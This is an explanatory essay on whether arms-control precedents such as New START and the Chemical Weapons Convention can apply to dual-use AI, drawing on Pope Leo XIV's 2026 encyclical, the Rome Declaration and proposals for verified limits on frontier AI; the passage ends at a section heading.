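# Can arms-control precedents apply to dual-use AI software?

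## What arms control limits, and what there is to limit in AI

Arms control means that states agree to limit how they make, hold, test or use weapons. Disarmament means reducing or eliminating a class of weapons. Governments have tried one or the other on battleships, poison gas, nuclear missiles and landmines, and over the past decade or so diplomats, researchers and campaigners have asked whether the same could be done with artificial intelligence (AI). In May 2026, Pope Leo XIV wrote that AI must be "disarmed" and compared the task with nuclear disarmament. An immediate difficulty with the comparison is that AI is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses, or both harmless and harmful ones, and often the same software serves both.

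Nuclear warheads are easier to limit than AI software because inspectors can count them. New START, the treaty that capped the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia from 2011 until February 2026, allowed each country up to 1,550 deployed warheads. To check the figure, inspectors visiting a missile base could count the reentry vehicles (the cones that carry warheads back through the atmosphere) on one missile, according to *New START Treaty*, a guide by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). The hosts could cover the cones, but only with a separate cover for each. In September 2020, the United States had 1,457 deployed warheads and Russia had 1,447, according to the US State Department's *New START Treaty Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2020).

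Anthropic's language model Claude helps people draft marketing emails, and it also helped US forces attack Iran, as Olson (2026) pointed out in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* It did so inside the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's software platform for intelligence and targeting. American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the Washington research institute CSIS. Defense One (2026) cautioned that Claude is only one part of Maven, and CSIS describes separate computer-vision models that find and mark possible targets in drone and satellite video.

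Maven also tracks freight. US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo for the American military, fed its aircraft movements and cargo flows into the platform. A bot then summarized the previous 24 hours, including late arrivals, in about 15 seconds, according to Vincent (2026), *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*. Vincent does not name the bot's language model, so the deliveries and strikes shared a platform but may not have shared a model. Nvidia's Nemotron models are central to the company's agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. These models are open-weight, which means anyone may download and alter them, so a parcel company and a targeting cell could run identical files.

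A trained AI model consists of its weights, which are numbers produced by training, and the code to run them. An inspector who opened the files containing the weights would find billions of numbers and no record of what the owner does with them. Nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has no comparable method for detecting harm before it happens.

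### Development, possession, transfer and use

Definitions of arms control tend to be long lists. The definition in NATO's *Arms control, disarmament and non-proliferation* includes agreed restraints on the development, production, stockpiling, proliferation, deployment and use of weapons. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) gives a similar list that starts earlier, at research. The entries can be grouped by whether a state promises not to develop a weapon (which includes testing and production), possess it, transfer it, or use it.

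Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *CWC Treaty*, forbids all four and requires parties to destroy existing stocks. Few agreements go so far. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 outlawed the use of gas in war but let its parties keep making and storing it. New START limited possession, but each country chose its own mix of missiles and bombers under the ceilings. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly restricts transfer and acquisition, since it aims to keep nuclear weapons from countries that do not have them.

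A limit can also apply to either a number or a property. *How to control?*, a teaching text of the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, compares New START's numerical ceilings with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The same text notes that autonomous functions in weapons "are intangible and cannot be counted", so a rule about them would have to resemble the INF Treaty more than New START. But an observer can work out a missile's range from its size and test flights, while software has few such outward signs.

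Disarmament also has two senses. The consortium's *Theoretical foundations* treats it both as an end state, in which a weapon no longer exists, and as a process, in which any reduction counts. The process has value of its own for missiles, because a country that scraps nine of its ten missiles has only one left, but deleting nine of ten copies of a model leaves the model intact.

### The parts of an agreement

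A prohibition alone gives a government little reason to trust its rivals. A working agreement also needs a definition of what it limits, a way to check compliance, some response to violations and terms for withdrawal. *Alternative Approaches to Arms Control in a Changing World* (Kartchner and Pitman, 2002) lists most of these among the provisions that formal treaties spell out, and New START had them all.

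New START limited intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles, heavy bombers and the warheads on them. Even for these weapons, the parties had to invent some definitions. A nuclear-armed bomber, for example, counted as one warhead however many bombs it carried. The treaty capped each country at 1,550 warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Each country could check the other's compliance through national technical means (its own satellites and other sensors), up to 18 on-site inspections a year, regular exchanges of data, and a notice within 48 hours whenever a treaty-limited item left the factory.

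The treaty was weaker at dealing with violations. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues explain in *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) that disputes went to a joint commission that decided by consensus, so it could impose nothing on an unwilling party. Kartchner and Pitman observe that very few treaties contain specific remedies, which leaves the injured country to withdraw, impose sanctions, rearm or, in the extreme, go to war. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019), from the UN's disarmament research institute UNIDIR, examined disputes under three US-Soviet treaties and concluded that settling them often depended more on politics than on technique. The most important factor was whether the parties still saw arms control as serving their security.

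The United States and Russia knew how to count warheads, but that did not save New START. Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February, and the United States responded by withholding its own data and notifications. Neither country used the clause that allowed it to withdraw if extraordinary events jeopardised its supreme interests, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Ten months later, negotiations on a successor had still not begun, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), although the American, Russian and Chinese presidents had promised a dialogue on nuclear risks when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Finding something countable in AI would probably solve only part of the problem.

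Withdrawal also matters more for a treaty on software than for one on missiles. A country that leaves a missile treaty needs time to build missiles, and its rivals can use that time to react. Lamberth and Scharre note that changing a program is far quicker than building another missile or an enrichment plant.

### What AI is made of

AI software has three main ingredients: code, data and weights. Code is the set of programs that define, train and run a model. Data is the text, images, video or other material from which the model learns. Weights are the result of training, during which the code adjusts them repeatedly until the model's outputs fit the data better. Developers can later fine-tune the weights for a special purpose with a little more training, without repeating the expensive first round.

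Training a large model takes many thousands of specialised chips, a data centre to house and cool them, and a great deal of electricity. Researchers call the computing work "compute" and measure it in arithmetic operations, though they also use the word for the chips. The heaviest users are the developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. This definition is awkward for a treaty because, unlike a warhead of 2011, which was still a warhead in 2026, a model can stop meeting the definition as newer ones surpass it. The frontier models of 2023 are ordinary by now.

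For arms control, the important distinction is between files and hardware. Code, data and weights are files. Copying them costs almost nothing, leaves the original in place and may leave no trace that another country could observe. Developers can guard their files, but they cannot reliably recall leaked copies. Lamberth and Scharre give the example of LLaMA, a language model that leaked onto the message board 4chan although Meta had tried to restrict access to it. A chip, by contrast, is in one place at a time, and each additional one has to be made in a factory. Large data centres are harder still to hide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, assumes that intelligence agencies probably already know where they are.

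This is why many proposals for controlling AI are proposals for controlling chips. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, describes writers who list AI's software basis, fast change and opacity as obstacles and then borrow the idea of controlling an input from nuclear policy. In AI, chips take the place of enriched uranium and plutonium.

Limiting compute is an imperfect substitute for limiting software, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result. Lamberth and Scharre report that the compute required for one standard image-recognition task halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. A fixed ceiling on compute would therefore permit increasingly capable models. Lamberth and Scharre add that using a trained model takes far less compute than training it, so chip controls become much less effective once the weights have been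 released or leaked. This applies to running a single copy, but a large military or company that wanted to run many thousands at once would still need a data centre.

### Three things people mean by controlling AI

People who argue about AI arms control often want to limit different things. Some want to limit autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. An agreement about these would cover a kind of weapon, as the landmine treaty does. Others want to limit the military use of general-purpose models such as Claude, which are not weapons in the ordinary sense. The Pentagon reached agreements with seven technology companies in May 2026, and the Associated Press' *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI* (2026) noted that the technology can shorten the time needed to find and strike a target and also help organise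 maintenance and supplies. A treaty on military use would have to distinguish between such uses of the same technology. Still others want to limit the development of frontier AI itself, by anyone and for any purpose, because they fear what the most capable systems could do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concentrates on general-purpose systems and treats autonomous weapons as a separate subject for agreement.

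Much of the dispute comes from confusing these objects, as the quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026 shows. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that kept Claude out of fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance, while the Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use". A ban on autonomous weapons, even if perfectly observed, would have left Maven running as before, because in CSIS's account a person selects the target and orders the strike. The retired admiral Mark Montgomery likewise said of the Iran campaign, in CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war*, that "a human is still in the loop". Yet many readers might conclude from the quarrel that Anthropic wanted its model out of targeting.

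Arguments against control also blur the differences between possible limits. Lamberth and Scharre liken AI to electricity and say that a ban on all of it would be like 19th-century states declaring "No industrialization". This objection is hard to answer if the proposal is to ban every military use of AI. It has much less force against a ban on one kind of drone, and Lamberth and Scharre themselves think that some narrow limits might work. It also doesn't apply to a ceiling on the largest training runs, which would leave most AI alone. Supporters of control make the opposite mistake when they cite the visibility of data centres, which helps to police frontier development but not a small attack drone whose software runs on an onboard chip.

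### The main precedents

The table gives the agreements that writers on AI cite most often. Dates are those of signature or, for the export-control arrangements, of founding.

| Agreement | Date | Object limited | Is compliance checked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval treaties (Washington and London) | 1922, 1930, 1936 | Size, guns and, until 1936, total tonnage of warships | No inspections; parties told one another what they were building |
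| Geneva Protocol | 1925 | Use of chemical and biological weapons in war | No |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1968 | Spread of nuclear weapons | Yes, through inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency |
| SALT I interim agreement | 1972 | Launchers for long-range missiles | Yes, but only by each country's own satellites and sensors |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1972 | Biological and toxin weapons | No formal process |
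| INF Treaty | 1987 (ended 2019) | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Yes, through mutual inspections |
| New START | 2010 (expired 2026) | Deployed long-range warheads, missiles and bombers | Yes, through mutual inspections until these lapsed |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1993 | Chemical weapons | Yes, through inspections by a permanent body, the OPCW |
| Mine Ban Treaty | 1997 | Anti-personnel mines | No routine inspections; states report on their stockpiles |
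| Convention on Cluster Munitions | 2008 | Cluster munitions | No routine inspections; states report on their stockpiles |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | Exports of missiles and their technology | No; each member licenses its own exports |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | Exports of conventional arms and dual-use goods | No; members share information and license their own exports |

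In every agreement in the table that provides for inspectors, they inspect something physical. Only the two export-control arrangements list any software, and under them each government polices its own exporters. But Lamberth and Scharre count the bans on mines and cluster munitions among the treaties that have worked without inspection. The precedents are therefore compatible with quite different conclusions about AI.

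### Four positions

Pope Leo XIV has been the most prominent voice for the moral and religious position that humanity has a duty to disarm AI, in a broader sense than scrapping weapons. Advocates of a verified limit want states to restrict the development of the most powerful systems and to check one another's compliance by monitoring chips and data centres. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a treaty of this kind. Supporters of narrower bans would prohibit particular weapons and uses, above all autonomous weapons, and leave the general technology alone. Opponents of AI arms control answer that nobody can verify such limits on software, and that a country that kept them would give the advantage to one that did not.

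## The moral and religious case for disarming AI

Pope Leo XIV signed the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) on 15 May 2026 and presented it at the Vatican ten days later. An encyclical is one of the highest forms of Catholic teaching, and Leo addressed this one to everyone as well as to the world's 1.4 billion Catholics, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Pope's Historic Encyclical* (2026). His demand to "disarm" AI comes in a discussion of who controls the technology and who is accountable for it, two chapters before the passages on war in the last chapter. Much of what he means by "disarm" has little to do with weapons.

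### Why Leo thinks AI needs disarming

Leo XIV begins his argument in paragraph 104 by denying that AI is morally neutral. Designers decide what a system measures, ignores and optimises, and how it classifies people, and he thinks these decisions already reflect a view of what people are worth. On this account, a welfare program that scored some applicants as less deserving and gave them no way to appeal would be unjust even if the officials running it meant well. Leo concludes that people must judge a system's design as well as its use.

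This challenges how governments tend to think about dual-use goods, which is to treat them as neutral and ask what the owner wants them for. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, bans or allows a chemical according to the purpose for which someone holds it. Leo's point is most convincing for a system that makes one kind of decision, such as marking vehicles as targets, because its designers had to choose what counts as a target. It is less helpful for general-purpose models. Their developers also make moral choices, such as which requests a model should refuse, but those choices do not settle whether a customer uses the model to schedule freight or to plan strikes, so an inspector who had examined the design would still need to ask about the use.

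Paragraphs 105 to 107 are about responsibility. The inner workings of many AI systems are opaque, so it is hard to say who should answer for a bad result. Leo wants every stage, from design to use, to have someone identifiable who can justify decisions and repair harm. He argues that abstract appeals to ethics will not achieve this without laws, independent oversight and politicians who are willing to act. He thinks "alignment", the technical work of making AI act on human values, will not achieve it either if a handful of companies decide which values those are. He therefore asks for a politics "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating".

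Advocates of a limit on frontier AI can find some support here, though less than the phrase "disarming AI" suggests. Paragraph 106 defends a slower pace in *adopting* AI. A hospital could wait a year to buy a diagnostic system without affecting what the leading laboratories train in the meantime. Paragraph 107 does not specify what politics should slow down. Leo came closer to the laboratories' own decisions in a speech on 30 October 2026, which the Vatican published in Italian as *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita (30 ottobre 2026)*. He said that a reliable system that serves people is worth more than an extraordinarily powerful one whose consequences nobody can properly foresee or control. This argument supports restraint at the frontier but does not propose a limit.

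Leo XIV writes in paragraph 108 that AI tends to increase the power of those who already have money, expertise and data, and that small groups can use it to steer markets and elections. Paragraph 109 applies the principles of Catholic social teaching to this problem. The common good requires people to name the new monopolies. Subsidiarity, the principle that decisions belong at the lowest level able to make them, requires that communities be able to correct a system, not merely supervise it under standards set elsewhere. Justice requires asking who gets to train the models and who simply has to live with them.

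### The senses of "disarm"

Leo XIV introduces the word "disarm" only in paragraph 110. To disarm AI is to free it from "the mentality of 'armed' competition", which he finds in business and intellectual competition as well as among armies. This mentality drives a race for more powerful algorithms and larger datasets. Disarming AI also means denying that technical power gives anyone a right to govern, ending monopoly control of the technology, and opening it to debate among different cultures. Leo adds that it does not mean rejecting technology.

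Leo uses "disarm" more broadly than an arms-control negotiator would, and he did so before the encyclical. His message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2026 called for an "unarmed and disarming" peace, which he traced to the unarmed struggle of Jesus, according to Catholic World Report's *Pope Leo XIV warns against destructive spiral of autonomous weapons and escalation* (2025). The encyclical's last chapter includes a heading on the need to disarm words.

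The table sorts the senses by what a treaty could do about each. The last sense comes from Leo's speeches, which connect the word directly with weapons.

| Sense of "disarm" | What would have to change | Could a treaty do it? |
|---|---|---|
| End the mentality of armed competition | The conviction of governments and companies that they must outrun their rivals | Not directly, though it could limit what rivals race to build |
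| Deny that technical power gives a right to govern | Political attitudes and the influence of technology companies | No |
| Break monopoly control | Ownership of data, chips and models | In part; competition and data laws within each country would do most of the work |
| Open AI to debate and to many cultures | Who takes part in decisions about AI | Hardly; states could promise to consult, but little more |
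| Keep lethal decisions human | The design and use of weapons | Yes, through a ban on autonomous weapons or rules for their use |

No treaty can forbid a mentality, but rivals often race because each fears that the other is racing, and an agreement that let each see the other stop would remove part of the motive. A treaty may also depend on a change of attitude. If politics settles treaty disputes more often than technique does, as UNIDIR concluded, that change may have to come before the treaty and continue after it. This is probably the best arms-control argument for taking Leo's widest sense of the word seriously. It supplies no clause for an agreement, but without something like it governments would have little reason to negotiate one or stay in it.

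Breaking monopoly control, on the other hand, can work against arms control. A non-proliferation treaty is meant to keep a dangerous technology in few hands, and a limit on frontier AI would be much easier to police if only a few companies could build it. Leo wants AI to be "welcoming and accessible". A company that published the weights of its best model would quickly loosen its own monopoly, but it could not take the model back. Someone who wanted both kinds of disarmament would have to choose between them, at least for the most dangerous models.

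One compromise may be to share what AI produces while restricting the models themselves. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a rough precedent, since it promises peaceful nuclear technology to countries that give up the bomb. Some of the language in Leo XIV's October speech fits this approach. He spoke of access to the benefits of innovation, including medical care and knowledge, which a country can receive without holding any model weights. But the same few companies and governments would still decide what to train, which is the arrangement criticized in paragraph 109.

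### The comparison with nuclear disarmament

Leo compared disarming AI to nuclear disarmament in his address at the launch on 25 May, though paragraph 110 does not mention nuclear weapons. The Vatican's press office published the address in *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). Leo said the Church has long worked for nuclear disarmament because every great technical power affects people's lives and so needs moral judgment and public control. He said AI must be disarmed "in a similar sense", meaning freed from the ways of thinking that make it an instrument of domination, exclusion and death.

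In the next sentence of the address, Leo shifts the comparison to nuclear energy, saying that AI must likewise serve everyone and the common good. Nuclear disarmament aims to eliminate warheads, which have no civilian use. But nuclear energy is dual-use, and governments have tried to keep it while preventing its diversion to bombs. If any nuclear precedent matches Leo's meaning, it is therefore the International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards, under which inspectors check that civilian nuclear material stays civilian, rather than New START's ceilings on warheads.

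Nuclear safeguards work because inspectors can weigh and measure uranium and plutonium. Leo did not claim that anyone could do the same with software, and told the audience, "We do not possess technical answers". His comparison concerns a duty and leaves the method open, so the common objection that nobody can count algorithms does not refute it. The objection does show how little practical guidance the comparison gives. The comparison also offers little encouragement, because the Church has pursued nuclear disarmament for decades and New START had expired three months before Leo spoke.

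Leo also addressed a different audience than a treaty does. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, attended the encyclical's launch, and Leo thanked him by name. The encyclical observes that private and often transnational companies now drive technology more than states do (paragraph 5), and it appeals directly to developers, for whom every design choice "reflects a vision of humanity" (paragraph 111). A moral appeal can reach developers directly, without going through their governments as a treaty must. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons, which shows that a company can hold to a moral limit without a treaty. But one company can secure little alone, since the Pentagon could turn to other companies.

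### What the encyclical asks of AI in war

The passages on war are more definite. Leo warns that the growing ease of deploying autonomous weapons makes war more "feasible" and less subject to human control, in a sentence quoted in *‘AI needs to be disarmed’*. He rules out handing the decision to use lethal force to opaque or automated processes. That decision must stay under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control", as quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026).

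Paragraph 199 gives criteria for judging particular systems, and the National Catholic Reporter's *AI will make war worse, Pope Leo warns* quotes several of them. The people who design, train, authorise and use a system must answer for their decisions. Speed and efficiency must not be the supreme motive for irreversible decisions. Target selection must not confuse combatants with non-combatants or ignore the effect on defenceless populations.

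These criteria cover more than a ban on autonomous weapons would. Such a ban would not cover Maven, but Leo's criterion on speed might. On the first day of the war with Iran, Maven supported an average of about one strike every 86 seconds. The average does not show how long anybody considered a given strike, because planners may have picked many targets beforehand and several teams may have worked at once. But it does raise the question of whether human control was effective and self-aware, which takes more than having a human in the loop. The criterion would be hard to turn into a treaty rule, because negotiators would have to say how much time or attention a decision needs, and an inspector would have to find out afterwards whether an officer had given it.

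When Leo XIV calls for a "verifiable" chain of responsibility in paragraph 199, he means that it should be possible to trace who designed, authorised and used a system. In arms control, verification has a different meaning, which is gathering and judging evidence on whether a country keeps an agreement. A government could meet Leo XIV's requirement with good records and its own military courts, without ever admitting a foreign inspector. Paragraph 200 does ask for a "shared framework", including at the international level, but this could be a treaty, a code of conduct or a set of common standards, and does not necessarily mean inspections.

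Press accounts have also shortened Leo's remark that "just war" theory is outdated. The theory is a long tradition of thought about when a state may go to war and how it may fight. The Next Century Foundation calls it striking that Leo claims the theory is obsolete in the world of AI. In the full sentence, which Catholic Review prints, Leo says that people have too often used the theory to justify any kind of war, and he calls it outdated "without prejudice to the right to self-defense in the strictest sense". He also keeps the distinction between combatants and non-combatants, which is one of the tradition's central rules.

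The exception for self-defense matters for any agreement on AI weapons. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Pope's Mandate on AI Is a Moral Safeguard for Our Times* points out that Ukraine has used AI and autonomous weapons to defend itself against Russia. Few people would deny a country in that position the means to survive, and Leo's text does not ask it to stop fighting. But the right to fight does not include the right to use any weapon. A country under attack may not use poison gas, for example, and Leo would presumably say the same about a machine that chooses its own human targets. Ukraine would still be free to use AI for navigation or for finding tanks. The ban would conflict with its defense only where letting machines choose human targets gives a military advantage that nothing else could replace.

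Leo rejects the view that such conflicts make restraint naive. According to the National Catholic Reporter, the encyclical rejects as irresponsible a political "realism" that treats war as inevitable and dismisses peace and dialogue as utopian. The last chapter goes on to cover reviving dialogue and the necessity of diplomacy and multilateralism. This only partly answers the opponents of AI arms control, because a government can believe that peace is possible and still worry that a rival will cheat.

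### From Francis to the Geneva appeal

Leo inherited the demand about weapons from the previous pope, Francis, who told G7 leaders in June 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. In a message to a conference on AI ethics in Hiroshima the following month, Francis asked governments to reconsider developing autonomous weapons and ultimately to ban their use, according to the National Catholic Register's *Pope Francis Tells AI Leaders*. In his peace message for 2024, he had also recommended a treaty on the development and use of AI in general, which is a much larger undertaking. *Antiqua et nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence that two Vatican departments issued in January 2025, repeated the call for a ban on using autonomous weapons.

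In February 2026 the Vatican went further and renewed its call for a moratorium on *developing* AI weapons. A ban on use would let states build and keep such weapons, as the Geneva Protocol did with gas, while a moratorium on development would apply before the weapons existed. According to Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development* (2026), the Vatican's representative made the appeal to the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva forum that includes all the nuclear powers, and said in the same speech that years of stalemate had deprived the forum of its reason to exist.

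By October Leo was looking to a more promising forum, the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, due to be held in Geneva in November. The convention restricts weapons such as blinding lasers, and its parties could decide at the conference to start negotiations on autonomous weapons. In his speech of 30 October, Leo said that decisions affecting life, freedom and the use of force must remain under human oversight, that AI must "for this reason" be disarmed, and that the states meeting in Geneva should take concrete steps toward a ban. The English wording is in Silverman (2026), *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*. The speech connected the word "disarm" from paragraph 110 to the passages on war in paragraphs 198 to 200, and turned the call into a specific request to governments. In the same part of the speech, Leo also warned about lists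 of suspects and border databases, which a weapons treaty would not cover.

Other religious groups have made similar demands. Christian, Buddhist and Muslim groups joined a 2023 interfaith statement that called for "urgent united action against killer robots", according to Human Rights Watch. The organisers of the Hiroshima conference included Jewish, Muslim and Japanese interfaith bodies, among them a commission of Israel's Chief Rabbinate and the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace. Representatives of Hinduism, Zoroastrianism and the Bahá’í faith also attended. Rabbi Eliezer Simcha Weisz, one of the opening speakers, said that believers have a particular responsibility to bring moral clarity to AI. These groups agree broadly, but much more clearly on killing by machines than on who should own AI or how fast companies should develop it.

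*The machines must not choose who dies* (Owuamanam, 2026) applies "disarm" literally to weapons. Owuamanam, a Jesuit in training and humanitarian worker, wants a binding treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons designed to target people and strictly limit the rest. Drawing on work in the Global South, Owuamanam also argues on grounds of justice that automated force will most harm the people least able to build or resist such weapons. This argument connects Leo's concern about monopoly with the concern about killing, and it gives poorer states a reason to support a ban even if they have no autonomous weapons to give up.

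### The declaration at Castel Gandolfo

In July 2026 more than 200 people met at Castel Gandolfo, the popes' traditional summer residence, to discuss AI and nuclear war. Clarke (2026) reports in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* that they included Nobel laureates, nuclear experts, religious leaders, and AI specialists from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They adopted the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), or the Rome Declaration, whose subtitle uses Pope Leo's phrase "unarmed and disarming peace".

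The declaration is closer to arms control than the encyclical is. It calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into the command, control and launch of nuclear weapons, and for governments and companies to make a coordinated slowdown of frontier AI possible through verification and outside evaluations. It also opposes fully automated recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people, unless someone can monitor and halt it.

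Mares reported in *Nobel laureates call pope's encyclical a 'clarion call'* that the signatories wanted a treaty banning AI from nuclear launch systems. The declaration states that an automated system should never make the final decision to launch, but its proposed treaty is narrower than Mares reported and would prohibit only *reckless* integration. A state could therefore use AI to analyse warning data and maintain that its integration was careful. The narrower wording may have been deliberate, since nuclear states would be unlikely to accept a total ban and their warning systems already use software throughout. But the treaty would need to define recklessness, which the declaration does not do.

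The same document is far more exact about nuclear weapons than about AI. It calls for the verifiable and irreversible elimination of nuclear weapons within a time-bound framework. Until then, it calls for lower alert levels, longer decision times and a move away from launching on warning of an attack. Governments already know how to describe each of these measures. The AI clauses give no threshold or date for the slowdown. Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, whom Clarke quotes, called the declaration a useful starting point whose practical value would depend on governments turning its principles into rules.

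Secular appeals often have the same gap. Clarke describes a late-July statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, in which more than 1,300 AI developers and company leaders asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to pace automated AI research. Clarke calls the request vague. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, was more specific about what should stop. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. The institute campaigns against extreme risks from technology, and a year later it co-sponsored the Vatican meeting at which Leo made the Geneva appeal.

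### Acts that are wrong whoever gains by them

Most arguments for arms control appeal to each side's interests. Each side gives something up because the other does, and each needs to know that the other has done so. The moral case need not depend on this bargain. If it is wrong to let a machine decide to kill a person, it is wrong for every army, including one whose enemy does it. Similarly, a state that refrains from torture does not usually insist on inspecting its rivals' prisons first.

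Leo and Francis argue that delegated killing is wrong in this way because it degrades human dignity and because it shields politicians and commanders from the moral weight of their decisions. On the first point, Leo XIV said in October, quoting paragraph 99 of the encyclical, that AI systems have no body, do not experience joy or pain, and do not know from within what responsibility means. A machine that selects a person to die therefore cannot grasp what it is doing. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric, made a secular version of the argument in August. In a passage quoted by Silverman, they warned that the world was close to crossing "a moral red line: the autonomous targeting of humans by machines".

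The case for banning autonomous weapons is harder to make if one would kill fewer civilians than frightened soldiers would. Someone who opposed such weapons only because they make mistakes would have to accept that one. The argument about responsibility would also weaken if Leo's own criteria worked, because designers, trainers and commanders could be traced and held to account. That would leave the argument about dignity, and people disagree about how strong it is. A defender can say that a person has a claim not to be killed by the output of a classification program, however accurate. A critic can reply that the civilians the machine would have spared also have a claim, and that they would hardly choose to die so that a human could make the decision. The case for an absolute ban depends more on this disagreement than on any fact about the technology.

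Even if the absolute argument succeeds, it covers only a small part of AI, namely autonomous weapons and, in the declaration's terms, automated nuclear launch. It does not apply to training a large model, which is nothing like an act of killing. The reasons for limiting frontier AI concern what such systems might do and who would gain power from them, and people can weigh those reasons against the benefits. The superintelligence statement acknowledges this, since it would lift its prohibition once the conditions were met. A government may also fairly ask what happens if it stops and others do not, because a risk from superintelligence would remain as long as anyone kept building it. The moral case for limiting frontier AI therefore depends more on verification than the moral case against autonomous weapons does.

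The other main argument is that norms have to come before enforcement. Governments seldom pay for inspectors to police conduct that nobody yet regards as wrong. In paragraph 123 of the encyclical, Leo XIV lists moral demands that became laws and institutions: the founding of the Red Cross, the abolition of slavery, the United Nations, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the 1951 Refugee Convention. The list contains no weapons treaty, but arms control has at least one comparable case. States banned the use of poison gas in 1925 but did not agree on inspections for chemical weapons until 1993.

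That interval of 68 years is also a problem. Leo concedes that moral progress is slow and suffers setbacks, and observes in paragraph 106 that awareness and norms develop more slowly than technology. A norm against some use of AI might form only after armies had come to depend on that use. Leo proposes slowing the technology down, but that would require an agreement among competitors, so the norm would have to be effective before it had time to form. The problem is less severe for autonomous weapons, where campaigners have been working since 2013 and, according to Human Rights Watch, 130 states had expressed support for a binding instrument by May 2026.

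### No threshold, inspector or sanction

Critics can fairly say that the encyclical does not describe an agreement, and that a government could endorse all of it without changing what it builds. The Next Century Foundation objects that the encyclical's framework depends on human dignity, transparency and accountability, which are abstract terms that need concrete applications. The encyclical also lacks much of what a working treaty contains. Leo does not say how much autonomy makes a weapon unacceptable or how large a training run would be too large, and he includes no provisions for inspecting suspected violators or penalising proven ones.

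Leo XIV's defenders can answer that a moral text needs only to set out what people must not do and why, while diplomats and engineers work out how to prevent it. Someone who said that slavery was wrong did not have to design the naval patrols that would stop the slave ships. In the launch address, Leo said he did not wish to displace people with expertise and instead offered wisdom about what it is to be human.

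This answer works for inspectors and sanctions. It is weaker on what should be limited, because a moral text must at least identify the act it condemns. Leo does so for lethal decisions, but "disarm AI," in the sense of ending armed competition, does not identify an act in the same way. A laboratory that trains a larger model out of commercial rivalry does the same thing as one that trains that model to find new medicines, and a negotiator would have to draft a rule for both.

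Leo seems to have seen part of the problem by October. He told the Vatican meeting that the principles that should guide AI are mostly known, and that the most urgent need is for international institutions to put them into practice. Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026) lists shared standards, independent oversight, and ways for people to examine and challenge decisions about AI and obtain remedies for harm. These would suit a court or a regulator better than an arms inspectorate. Remedies help someone wrongly refused a loan or a visa by an algorithm, but they come too late for someone killed by an autonomous weapon, and they would not help one government find out what another was training.

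## The case for a verified limit on frontier AI

Advocates of a verified limit start by asking how one government could find out what another is training, a question the moral appeals leave open. They want to prevent superintelligence, at least for now, because they think its makers might lose control of it. If a laboratory abroad lost control, a country that had banned such work at home would suffer along with everyone else.

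Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, make this case in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They write that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10%, and that governments already impose strict rules against dangers hundreds of times less likely. In a 2023 survey they cite, however, only 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if someone built AI that outperforms humans at every task. Nobody can reliably tell which respondents are right. But the argument would hold at a much lower figure, because even a 1% chance of extinction is far above what regulators tolerate elsewhere.

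### Why no country can stop alone

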